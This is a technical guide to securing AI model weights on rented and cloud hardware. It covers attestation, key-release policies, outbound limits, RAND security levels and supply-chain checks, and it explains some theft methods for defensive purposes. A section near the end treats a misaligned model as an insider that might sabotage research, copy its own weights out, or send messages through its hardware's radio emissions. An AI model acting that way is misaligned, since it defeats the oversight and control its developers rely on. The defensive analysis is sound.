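Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the unique identifier in each processor:

1. When an organisation installs a server, it reads the identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker.
2. It signs a certificate stating that this chip belongs to it.
3. The customer checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier there matches the one in the certificate.

A thief can't pass this test with a key extracted from their own server, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation never registered. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker if it sells a server or suspects tampering.

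Several other schemes do something similar. Sakurai's comparison supplies most of the limits below, and he is naturally inclined to favour his own design.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
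| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, using a TPM | Adds the TPM's weaknesses, and 300–550 milliseconds for its signed report |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration is costly and may need witnesses on site |

Intel is trying to standardise its version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Such a statement is weaker than proof of location, because a stolen server keeps its certificate until the owner revokes it.

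For a large provider's data centre, tying attestation to the individual machine is the most useful defence available now. It stops an outsider from passing off a tampered server as one of the provider's. It doesn't detect an interposer on a registered server, and Sakurai explicitly leaves dishonest insiders and supply-chain tampering to the organisation. A provider that wanted to steal the weights could vouch for a server it had tampered with.

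If an untrusted owner holds the hardware, the customer can only use the check to decide to withhold its keys. That is enough for a company choosing where to run its model, but it doesn't help someone who needs the machine to behave securely in that owner's hands, such as a government that wants exported chips to enforce its rules.

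## Loading weights onto a rented machine, step by step

A developer often runs its model on machines it doesn't own, for users who don't want either company to read their data. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma", an idea they take from NVIDIA. Users want privacy, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the data centre's operator has to guard against malicious code from its customers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that users also can't be sure that the model's owner won't misuse their data.

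Confidential computing helps the first two parties but makes the operator's problem harder, because encrypted memory hides a malicious program from the operator just as it hides weights. The operator has to rely on isolation between virtual machines and on knowing in advance what code it is hosting.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, is the fullest public design for this situation. It assumes that any party may attack the others and that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. NVIDIA has also published a reference architecture, last updated on 1 June 2026, for running proprietary models on a customer's own servers. In both designs, a key service releases the data key only to a machine that has proved what it is running.

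The example here is a developer serving a 1 TB model from a cloud server with eight GPUs.

### Building the loader and encrypting the weights

The developer first needs a program that can safely handle unencrypted weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a loader. It decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerators and runs the model on users' inputs. Anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer the loader, so it must contain no keys and nothing specific to the model. The same loader can then serve many models and rarely needs to change.

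Every party has a reason to check that the loader doesn't leak, but reading its source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles the program could add something. Users can't be sure that a loader compiled by the developer doesn't copy their prompts, and the developer can't be sure that one compiled by the cloud provider doesn't copy the weights. A reproducible build solves this by letting each party compile the same source code, get exactly the same file, and compare hashes. The compiler and other tools need checking too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk in which Aumasson and Merino showed that tools for building Intel SGX programs were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

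The developer then encrypts the weights with a data key, wraps that key, and signs the encrypted file so the loader can recognise an approved release. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes packaging the result as a container image, the standard format for delivering cloud software, so existing tools can store and transfer it.

The encrypted file can go into ordinary cloud storage, though the developer should still restrict access to it. A thief could keep a copy for years and decrypt it if the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

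### Setting the release policy

The release policy lists what a machine must prove before the key service will unwrap the data key. For this deployment, a reasonable policy would require that:

- the hashes of the start-up code and loader match approved values;
- the processor has recent firmware, with memory encryption on and debugging off;
- all eight GPUs are genuine, run approved firmware and are in confidential mode;
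- the cloud provider has registered this particular processor as its own;
- the request uses the production service's credentials.

Anyone who can edit the policy can get the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights and their key, and adds a rule that lets the attacker decrypt the weights without defeating the TEE. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing carefully where to run the key service.

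| Location of the key service | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own service, in the developer's account | May already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the account, could bypass or change the policy |
| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | The cloud provider can't edit the policy | The developer must build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect the connection |
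| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The same engineering work, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key service to be inside the TEE. Without permanent storage, the TEE would have to stay on to keep the key in memory, so the developer would need several running copies to avoid losing the key in a power cut. For a developer below SL4 that doesn't want to trust the cloud provider, a key service on its own machine seems the best compromise.

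NVIDIA's architecture has two versions that differ in who sets the approved values. In the virtual machine version, described in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the model's owner controls the key policy. In the container version, described in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the owner still defines the policy, but the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the approved values. An operator who could register values alone might approve a loader that copies the weights. The owner should therefore insist that no value takes effect without the owner's signature.

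### Starting the machine and releasing the key

The two designs follow much the same sequence, which NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out for virtual machines:

1. The cloud provider puts the GPUs in confidential mode and starts the approved image in a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the code as it starts.
2. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so this takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. It can happen during the checks, because the machine doesn't need the key yet.
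3. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The connection passes through the host, which can block it but can't read it.
4. The verifier, the part of the service that checks attestations, sends a nonce, here a fresh random number.
5. The virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPUs. The evidence includes the nonce, the measurements and the temporary public key.
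6. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or code, disabled security features, withdrawn certificates and GPUs in the wrong state.
7. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it to the virtual machine.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights piece by piece and passes them to the GPUs over their encrypted sessions. It then starts accepting requests.

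The nonce prevents the reuse of old evidence. The temporary public key stops a dishonest host from forwarding genuine evidence and keeping the data key for itself, because only the virtual machine has the matching private key. Neither protects against an attacker who can forge the evidence with a stolen attestation key.

Checking the GPUs may involve another company. In NVIDIA's container design, the verifier can send evidence to services run by NVIDIA or Intel. Intel (2026) now offers to check a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure. The verifier also needs NVIDIA's reference values for GPU firmware during the check, so NVIDIA advises isolated sites to store copies. Without a stored copy, a failed internet connection could stop the model from loading.

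The attestation exchange should add little delay, since it moves little data. Loading the weights into eight GPUs in confidential mode takes 13 to 36 seconds at the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, so the model could be ready within about a minute if the storage system can supply the weights that fast.

The GPUs must also have enough memory. NVIDIA validated its virtual-machine design on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which together have about 816 GB, too little for this model. The developer would need GPUs with more memory, such as the B200, which is also on NVIDIA's supported list.

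### Who holds which key

| Key | Holder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Developer | Shows that the weights are an approved release |
| Wrapping key | Developer's key service | Wraps and unwraps the data key |
| Data key | Key service while unwrapping it, then the virtual machine | Decrypts the weights |
| Temporary private key | Virtual machine | Receives the data key |
| Memory encryption key | Processor | Hides the virtual machine's memory from the host |
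| Attestation keys | Processor and GPUs, with certificates from their makers | Sign the evidence |
| Keys for a user's requests | User's device and the virtual machine | Hide prompts and answers from the cloud provider and the developer |

The cloud provider holds none of these keys if the developer runs its own key service. The last row applies only with end-to-end encryption, in which the user's device checks the attestation before sending anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also allow a simpler arrangement in which the cloud provider decrypts the prompts and forwards them to the TEE. This still protects the weights, but users have to trust the provider with their data.

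### Updating and revoking

The key service should log every key release, including which machine received the key and what code that machine was running. The developer should replace the wrapping keys regularly. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

The developer must approve the measurements of each new version of the loader before it can get a key. The developer must also withdraw approval from the old version, particularly if it had a security flaw. Otherwise an attacker could start the old loader on a genuine machine, let it get the key by passing the normal checks, and then use the flaw to take it over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

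Revoking access doesn't remove weights that a running server already has in memory. The developer could ask the cloud provider to switch the server off, but would have to rely on the provider to do it. A better option might be to write the loader so that it erases the weights and stops unless the key service renews its permission every hour. The developer could rely on the loader to do this because attestation covers its code. However, a key service outage lasting more than an hour would also shut down the model.

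### What each design has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper covers accelerators with and without their own TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which announced the paper, describes the version Anthropic was building. Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic put a small loader in its own virtual machine and left most of the serving software outside it.

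| | Anthropic's version | NVIDIA's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Cloud provider | The customer using the model |
| Code with access to readable weights | A small loader and the programs it accepts | A whole virtual machine, including the operating system and serving software |
| Hypervisor | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Physical security | Trusted to the cloud provider | Outside the threat model |
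| Evidence of the code running | Signed by a TPM | Signed by the processor and GPUs |
| Accelerator | Doesn't need its own TEE | Must be in confidential mode |

Anthropic's version is easier to check and update. Its engineers can change the outside software often without affecting the protection of the weights, whereas in NVIDIA's design every change to the serving software needs new approved values. But Anthropic's version relies on the cloud provider to secure the hypervisor and the building, so it would protect the weights from an intruder in Anthropic's serving software but not from a dishonest cloud provider.

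The way the loader accepts programs may also be a weakness. The outside software sends it programs to run on the accelerator, and the loader accepts only those that Anthropic has signed after review by several engineers. An intruder might still run signed programs in a harmful order, which is the kind of composition attack that Thiergart and colleagues warn about. Anthropic claims that the loader protects confidentiality whatever the rest of the system does, but doesn't explain in its post whether the loader checks the order.

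NVIDIA's design assumes less about the host software, but its physical security is weak for its intended setting. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says the developer keeps exclusive control of its weights when the model runs on a customer's premises. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, so the developer keeps that control only if the customer isn't willing to tamper with its own servers.

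NVIDIA's list of supported processors includes AMD's EPYC Milan, but the developer should exclude it because its attestation keys can be extracted. The validated servers use a newer Zen 5 chip, and the policy should require AMD's fix for Fabricked on that chip.

The developer may also have to trust the supplier of the key service. NVIDIA's example uses products from Fortanix, a security company, to check attestations and store keys. Either Fortanix or the customer can run these products. If the customer runs them, the developer should make sure that the customer's administrators can't change the policy, since it is meant to keep them out too.

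### Who runs this in production

None of these publications names a frontier developer that uses the complete design in production to protect its weights. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was "still early in this work" and that it was too soon to predict specific features. A developer could have adopted such a system since then without announcing it.

The closest example is Model Vault Encrypted, a product from the model developer Cohere. Cohere's *Security Model* describes how it runs models in confidential virtual machines with attested NVIDIA GPUs. The product is designed to hide users' prompts and answers, even from Cohere, rather than to prevent theft of the weights. Cohere says that it publishes the code it runs inside the TEE, though some of the hardware and cloud suppliers' firmware remains closed.

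The supporting software has become easier to obtain. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list version 1.0.0 of the container architecture as generally available. For virtual machines, NVIDIA says that Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, needs special builds on the host for AMD's and Intel's TEEs, while Ubuntu 25.10 supports both. In October 2025, Red Hat described its work as exploratory and not part of a supported product.

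### Errors that leave the service working

Engineers will notice immediately if the policy is too strict, because the model won't load, but everything appears to work if it is too loose. The developer therefore has to test the key service with machines it should reject, using a key that protects nothing valuable. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends several such tests. The last two tests in this table are not on NVIDIA's list.

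| Error | Consequence | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale approved values | After an update, good machines can't load the model; or an old, flawed loader still can | Refusals that name a changed measurement; or key releases to old code | Start a retired version and confirm that it gets no key |
| Unverified accelerator | The weights may go to a GPU that the host can read | Key releases with no GPU evidence in the log | Turn off confidential mode on one GPU |
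| Debug mode left on | The operator can inspect the loader's memory | A debug setting in the evidence, or a working remote login | Try to log in, attach a debugger and copy the memory |
| Weights written to a log or crash file | Readable weights may leave the TEE | Files of many gigabytes, or a sudden rise in storage use | Load dummy weights with a known pattern, crash the program and search all storage |
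| Key service that accepts any valid chip | An attacker can use their own machine and tamper with it at leisure | Key releases to an unfamiliar processor | Request the test key from a genuine but unregistered machine |

Accepting any valid chip is an easy mistake because the check still requires real hardware and a valid signature. If the policy also fails to check the code, the attacker can run a program that prints the data key. If the policy does check the code, the attacker has to run the approved loader, but can do so on a server at home where they can fit an interposer.

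Programs usually write crash files automatically, and a crash file containing even part of a GPU's share of the weights would be valuable to a thief. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires temporary readable files to stay in the virtual machine's protected storage, which deletes them at shutdown. Turning off crash files on production servers would be safer still, but it would make faults harder to diagnose.

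### When the approved code leaks

Even approved code may have a flaw. The loader has to read requests, weights and network messages, and a mistake in how it reads any of them could let an attacker take it over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a hostile host is well placed to exploit such a mistake because all the loader's traffic passes through it. The host can pretend to be a server that the loader contacts, such as the one that looks up network addresses, and send malformed replies.

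They recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the loader needs. NVIDIA's image likewise has no remote login and is supposed to contain only what it needs to load and serve the model. It still includes an inference server and GPU libraries, which are large, complicated programs, so the developer should plan for the possibility of a break-in.

### Slowing the weights down on their way out

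An attacker who has compromised the loader still has to send the weights somewhere, and a limit on outbound traffic slows this down. The limit has little effect on ordinary users, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
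| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Suppose the server produces 10,000 tokens per second across all users, and each token is about four bytes of text. The answers need only 0.32 megabits per second. An outgoing limit of 10 megabits per second would be about 30 times that, and the server could still receive weights at full speed. A model that produces video would need a much higher limit, which would protect it less.

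The limit has to cover the whole group of servers. If a developer has 1,000 servers, each limited to 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls all of them can send a different thousandth of the weights from each and copy 1 TB in about 13 minutes. A shared limit works better, but it would have to allow at least 320 megabits per second for the servers' answers, and at that rate copying 1 TB takes about seven hours. An attacker who used the full capacity would block customers' answers and attract attention, while one who used only 1% of it would need 29 days. The limit therefore mainly gives the developer more time to detect the theft, which helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic.

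A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight. This halves the transfer time, and the resulting model may be nearly as good.

Deciding who should enforce the limit is difficult on a rented machine. The developer can build it into the loader and verify it by attestation, but an attacker who takes over the loader can remove it. The cloud provider can enforce it on the network, where an attacker in the loader can't reach it, but the developer must then trust the provider. Using both seems sensible. The network limit should also cover storage, logs and backups, because an attacker could copy the weights to any of these and collect them later.

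Anthropic writes in its post that the loader might later add "an additional layer" of limits on outbound traffic from servers that hold readable weights. The post links to the announcement of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models, which suggests that the company already limited outbound traffic elsewhere. The post gives no figures. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centres can limit the rate of traffic in both directions at their gateways.

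### Copying a model through its answers

Users can imitate a model without stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, someone sends the model a large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The imitation is not exact, but it may be good enough to compete with the original.

Outbound limits don't prevent this. One million 1,000-token answers total about 4 GB, which takes 53 minutes to send at 10 megabits per second. Encryption and attestation don't help either, because the attacker is using the service as intended.

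Guo and Tomlinson recommend screening prompts before they reach the model, and logging users' requests and the model's answers to look for suspicious patterns. This conflicts with the promise of privacy to users. In NVIDIA's design, the developer can't see the inputs or outputs. NVIDIA also says customers benefit from depending less on metered access, but a customer running the model on its own servers could collect answers continuously without the developer knowing.

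Screening requests inside the TEE might satisfy both sides, since the developer would learn only that the software had blocked a request or that a customer had exceeded a quota. Anthropic has suggested a similar safety check, in which the loader would run a request only if a safety classifier had signed it. Such a check would be less effective against distillation, because each question can look ordinary and an attacker can spread a million of them over many accounts.

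## Judging whether a provider's hardware is good enough

Whether a provider's hardware is good enough depends on who might attack it. A security chip that stops another tenant may do nothing against a state that can send someone to open the server, so an owner of model weights should decide which attacker the hardware must stop before comparing products. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined the five security levels that later work on weight theft builds on.

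### The five security levels

Each level adds measures to those of the level below. The hardware in the SL5 row comes from the SL5 Task Force's draft standard.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what it asks of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Devices with a root of trust; a cloud provider's data centre; encryption of the weights as far as practical |
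| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keys in a key management system; weights only on servers; encrypted network traffic; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Dedicated devices for weights; searches for unauthorised devices; checks against a known-good configuration |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Confidential computing where available; hardware limits on output; source-code audits of the hardware in use |
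| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks; shielded racks; accelerators that resist tampering |

A security level describes a whole system, including its staff, software and buildings. A provider's server can help a developer reach SL3, but the server has no level of its own. RAND says its lists of measures are a starting point, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A provider that advertises "SL4 hardware" therefore can't have passed a RAND test for it, because RAND hasn't written one.

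To draw up the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks score 1 for every class of attacker up to SL3 but above 1 for states, so an owner whose most capable expected attacker is a criminal gang can disregard those eight.

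These scores are informed opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Some of their widest disagreements were about side channels. The highest levels, which have the strictest hardware requirements, are therefore the least certain.

Each score also refers to a single operation. If a group has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. RAND says the SL4 attackers can run such operations more than 100 times a year, though not all against the same company. An owner who expects repeated attempts needs a wider margin than the definition implies.

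Most commercial owners should probably study SL3 first, because it is the first level to cover insiders. SL2 leaves them out, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. Many of SL3's measures reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Authorised staff work through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security. Encryption by the owner's program and by the provider's drive could count as two layers, but not if one administrator's account controls both sets of keys.

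### What the SL5 draft would build

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, knowledge years ahead of published research, and access that a state has built up over decades. A separate security chip on the main board would give little protection against such an attacker, so the draft starts with the layout of the whole network.

Everything that handles the developer's most capable models belongs to an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and the programs that need direct access to them. (An enclave here is part of a network, not a TEE.) To run an experiment on the weights, a researcher writes the code outside the enclave, and the code must pass testing and be signed before it can run inside. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an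 enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that even a successful intruder can't send out the weights in a useful time.

Each Weight Enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may connect one enclave directly to another. Staff have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. The rule is so strict because a training run that exchanged 1 TB of updates between two sites every day would need a link of about 93 megabits per second, and a thief could use that link to take 1 TB of weights a day. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, and ask for better ideas.

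Other traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in series, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. The two must come from different suppliers, and each needs a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 3 or higher. If the eavesdropper has a 1% chance of knowing a flaw in each one, and the flaws are independent, the chance of reading the traffic is one in 10,000. But different brands can share a component. In the case of the ROCA flaw, one Infineon library weakened keys in many companies' products. Under the draft, suppliers are different if different companies make the encryptors, so a buyer should also ask which chips and cryptographic libraries are inside. Even with several encryptors, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can protect a long-distance link from a state.

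Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Racks in a Weight Enclave must reduce the power of those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works in the hardened rooms that hold the equipment.

A rented server that answers the public's questions can't meet these requirements, because the draft forbids outside connections. RAND assumed in 2024 that developers need their models to be available online, but Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that runs a model internally to automate its own AI research. A developer that also wanted to sell access to the same model would have to keep a second copy under weaker protection, and a thief would target that copy.

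Version 0.1 is also deliberately incomplete. It covers only the measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most of the others to later versions, so a company that met all its requirements would still not have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap and working prototypes among the taskforce's other planned products.

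### The model as a possible insider

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights outside the facility. They consider most of the defences against states useful against this threat too, and version 0.1 contains no measures aimed only at it. Guo and Tomlinson mention the threat in a single sentence, noting that AI agents' autonomy makes them insiders as well.

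Parts of the draft's architecture already take the risk into account. Experiments that a model writes and runs itself take place on confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves. The racks are shielded partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions. This threat is speculative, but the shielding is also needed against ordinary eavesdroppers.

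An owner today should give an AI agent no more access than a new employee in the same job would get. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production. If a rule requires two approvals, an agent shouldn't supply either. Two agents that run the same model aren't independent checks because they can share the same faults, as two encryptors with the same faulty library do.

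### Standards that nobody can pass yet

No certificate in AI data-centre security exists, so an owner cannot rely on one instead of making these judgements. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that the field lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices. Their draft, NIST SP 800-239, analyses threats and makes basic recommendations, so a provider cannot pass or fail it. Comments closed on 25 September 2026, according to NIST's page for the draft, and the July text still appears to be the latest version. The draft covers the computing equipment and mostly leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to other work.

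The draft is still useful for deciding what to ask a provider. Guo and Tomlinson rank altered firmware among the most significant threats because it has high privileges and survives a reinstall of the operating system. They also describe two risks in accelerators that providers seldom mention. If a provider doesn't clear a GPU's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. An attacker can also make a model on a GPU much less accurate with a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. This attack damages the model's weights without stealing them, so encryption alone isn't enough.

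Providers can show many certificates under older standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines the most widely used ones, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, to find where their assumptions fail for AI. They concern how a data centre is laid out, where it enforces security and what its operators can see. For example, an auditor may confirm that a provider controls access to its servers without checking whether the cables between GPUs carry unencrypted model weights. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) helps organisations match safeguards to their own risks, but it is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

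### What each kind of evidence establishes

A provider's white paper mostly just shows what the provider claims. It is still worth reading closely, because others can later disprove a precise claim. Repeating a claim in a respected publication doesn't make it stronger, so buyers should trace reassuring claims to their original source. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a statement by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The same page lists AMD's SEV and Intel's SGX among its commercial solutions. Researchers have defeated the memory protection of SGX and SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's technology, with an interposer that cost about $50.

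A contract term gives the provider a reason to keep its promise, because a deliberate breach would be costly. AWS, for instance, includes its restrictions on staff access in its service terms. Such terms are not evidence that the hardware works, however. The most valuable terms may be those that require the provider to report a break-in quickly and keep the logs, because the customer can then replace its keys in time.

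Certificates come from accredited outsiders, which is an improvement. A certificate is good evidence that an HSM has the required features but, as the Infineon flaws showed, weak evidence that nobody will find a new way to attack it.

An outside review can go further because the reviewers can follow up anything suspicious, but its value depends on what they were allowed to examine. AWS commissioned NCC Group's 2023 review of the Nitro System, which examined the design and, according to AWS, affirmed the company's claims about staff access. A design review can't show that each server matches the design. This one also focused on the interfaces that staff use, so it is poor evidence about attacks by someone who physically opens a server. It predates several years of changes to the hardware and software.

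The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme addresses the problem of changing versions. Approved reviewers examine a device's firmware, and the published summary identifies the reviewed version by its hash. A customer can compare that hash with the one in the device's attestation and learn whether the machine is running the code that the reviewers saw. An update changes the hash, so the customer should also ask how soon the provider has new versions reviewed.

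Reviews that vendors didn't commission are often the most informative, because the vendors don't choose the questions. Ivanov tested Supermicro's fixes, and Meijer and van Gastel took apart nine drives. Both reviews found serious faults in products whose makers advertised security features. A buyer can search for such reviews of every component at almost no cost. If nobody has published an attack, the component may be sound, or researchers may never have looked at it.

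Publishing source code lets anyone review it but doesn't mean that anyone has, so closed code that a competent outsider has examined line by line may be safer than open code that nobody has read. Publishing code is most useful together with a named reviewer, a reproducible build and attestation.

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence for the exact property it establishes, because it covers every possible input, which testing can't do. The leading example among cloud providers is AWS's proof that its Nitro Isolation Engine keeps virtual machines isolated from one another. But a proof about software holds only if the processor behaves as its maker describes. The StackWarp flaw in AMD's processors shows that this condition can fail, although it affected a different company's isolation technology. AWS's proof also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the memory modules. A customer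 should ask AWS which machine types run the proved code, and especially whether the GPU servers do.

For most buyers, the best combination is an outside review of the code and attestation that the rented machine is running that code. A proof also helps where one exists. White papers and general certificates are mainly useful for ruling providers out.

### From an open design to a real chip

A reproducible build lets anyone check that a program matches its source code, but a finished chip can't be hashed and compared with its published design in the same way. To get from Caliptra's published files to a finished processor, engineers turn the design into logic gates, arrange the gates, add the manufacturer's own circuits and send the result to a factory. Someone at any of these stages could add a small circuit that leaks a key when it receives a particular signal.

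Attestation doesn't rule out a hidden circuit, because the suspect chip signs the statement. A chip with such a circuit can hold a genuine key, measure its firmware correctly and pass every check. The buyer therefore has to guard against tampering at the factory and during delivery by other means.

Thiergart and colleagues draw most of those means from NIST's existing guidance on supply chains:

- Buyers keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much damage each could do, and contracts extend the security requirements to subcontractors.
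- Inspectors examine critical parts before use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, analysis of the materials and electrical tests.
- Buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.
- Chip makers use anti-tamper techniques during design and manufacture as well as in the finished product.

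Testing a sample works well for finding a fault that every chip shares, but badly for finding tampering with a few. Suppose that 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 contain a hidden circuit and the buyer tests 100. The sample has about a 10% chance of including even one of the 10, and the buyer would have to test about 670 to raise that chance to 50%. Even if the sample included one, a circuit that waits for a secret signal would probably pass the test.

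Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from any one of them, but it is difficult because so few companies make suitable accelerators. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive chips, but private companies generally can't use it without a government contract. Guo and Tomlinson add that intense demand has shortened development cycles and left the supply chain for AI hardware concentrated and poorly secured. At present, no buyer can get proof that a chip is free of tampering by a state that can influence the factory. Keeping the weights on a network that strictly limits outbound data is a better defence, because a hidden circuit would still have to get the weights out of the building.

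### A working checklist

An owner can ask a provider these questions before sending any weights. The third column shows which risks remain after a good answer.

| Question | Acceptable evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the firmware of the CPUs, BMC and accelerators before it runs? | A list of the components covered, and a test in which altered firmware fails | That the approved firmware has no flaws |
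| Who can unwrap the data key? | A policy under the owner's control, and a certificate for the HSM's exact version | That an approved machine is free of intruders |
| Does encryption cover all traffic between servers, including RDMA? | Written confirmation for the machine type, with logs or a recording from the network | That the cards and switches handle the traffic safely |
| Can the provider's staff read the server's memory? | Attestation from the chip maker, or an outside review of staff access | That the memory withstands a physical attack |
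| Can the host read the accelerator's memory? | The accelerator's own attestation, with confidential mode on | That nobody can open the chip package |
| Does the provider clear accelerators between customers? | A test in which the next customer searches for a known pattern | That no data remain where customers can't look |
| Who has reviewed the firmware? | A public report with a hash that matches the machine's attestation | Anything outside the reviewers' scope |
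| Who handled the hardware before it entered service? | Supplier and delivery records, and inspection reports | That the factory built the intended circuit |
| What happens to old drives? | A signed record of a hard erase, or a witnessed shredding | That no other copy of the data or key exists |
| What can AI agents do on the management systems? | A list of their permissions, and logs of human approvals | That the people approving understood the request |
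| What happens after a break-in? | A contract with a deadline for telling customers | That the provider will notice the break-in |

A provider may have good reasons not to answer some of these questions in public, and a large customer can often see more under a confidentiality agreement. If the provider also refuses to answer privately, that should count against it.

### AWS on its public documents

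A developer deciding whether to rent GPU servers from AWS may have only published material to go on. That material covers firmware well, because it lists what the Nitro Controller checks before the processors start. But customers can't test those checks with altered firmware themselves, so they depend on AWS's description.

The evidence that AWS restricts staff access is unusually strong for a cloud provider. AWS has published the design, an outside firm has reviewed it, and the service terms repeat the main restrictions. The isolation proof adds evidence of protection against other tenants on machines that run the proved code. All of this evidence concerns the system's ordinary operation. AWS also supplies the attestation, so a customer can't use it to detect dishonesty by AWS.

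The result for network encryption is mixed, because neither AWS's list of machine types nor its connection logs show whether training traffic over EFA is encrypted. The answers on accelerators are even weaker, and the developer would have to ask whether the host can read a given chip's memory.

RAND's SL4 list requires outsiders to have audited the source code of all the hardware in use. The Nitro chips are proprietary, and the public documents don't show that this has been done. On the public evidence, AWS seems a sound basis for an SL3 system if the developer adds its own encryption and controls its own staff's access, but that evidence doesn't establish SL4. AWS may well have better evidence that it doesn't publish, and a developer worried about attacks by states should insist on seeing it.

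### Which developers have reached which level

Developers don't publish verified positions on this scale. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, but said that nobody had stated any of this publicly. A RAND report that extends the levels to research ideas suggests that most frontier developers might already follow practices like those at its lower levels.

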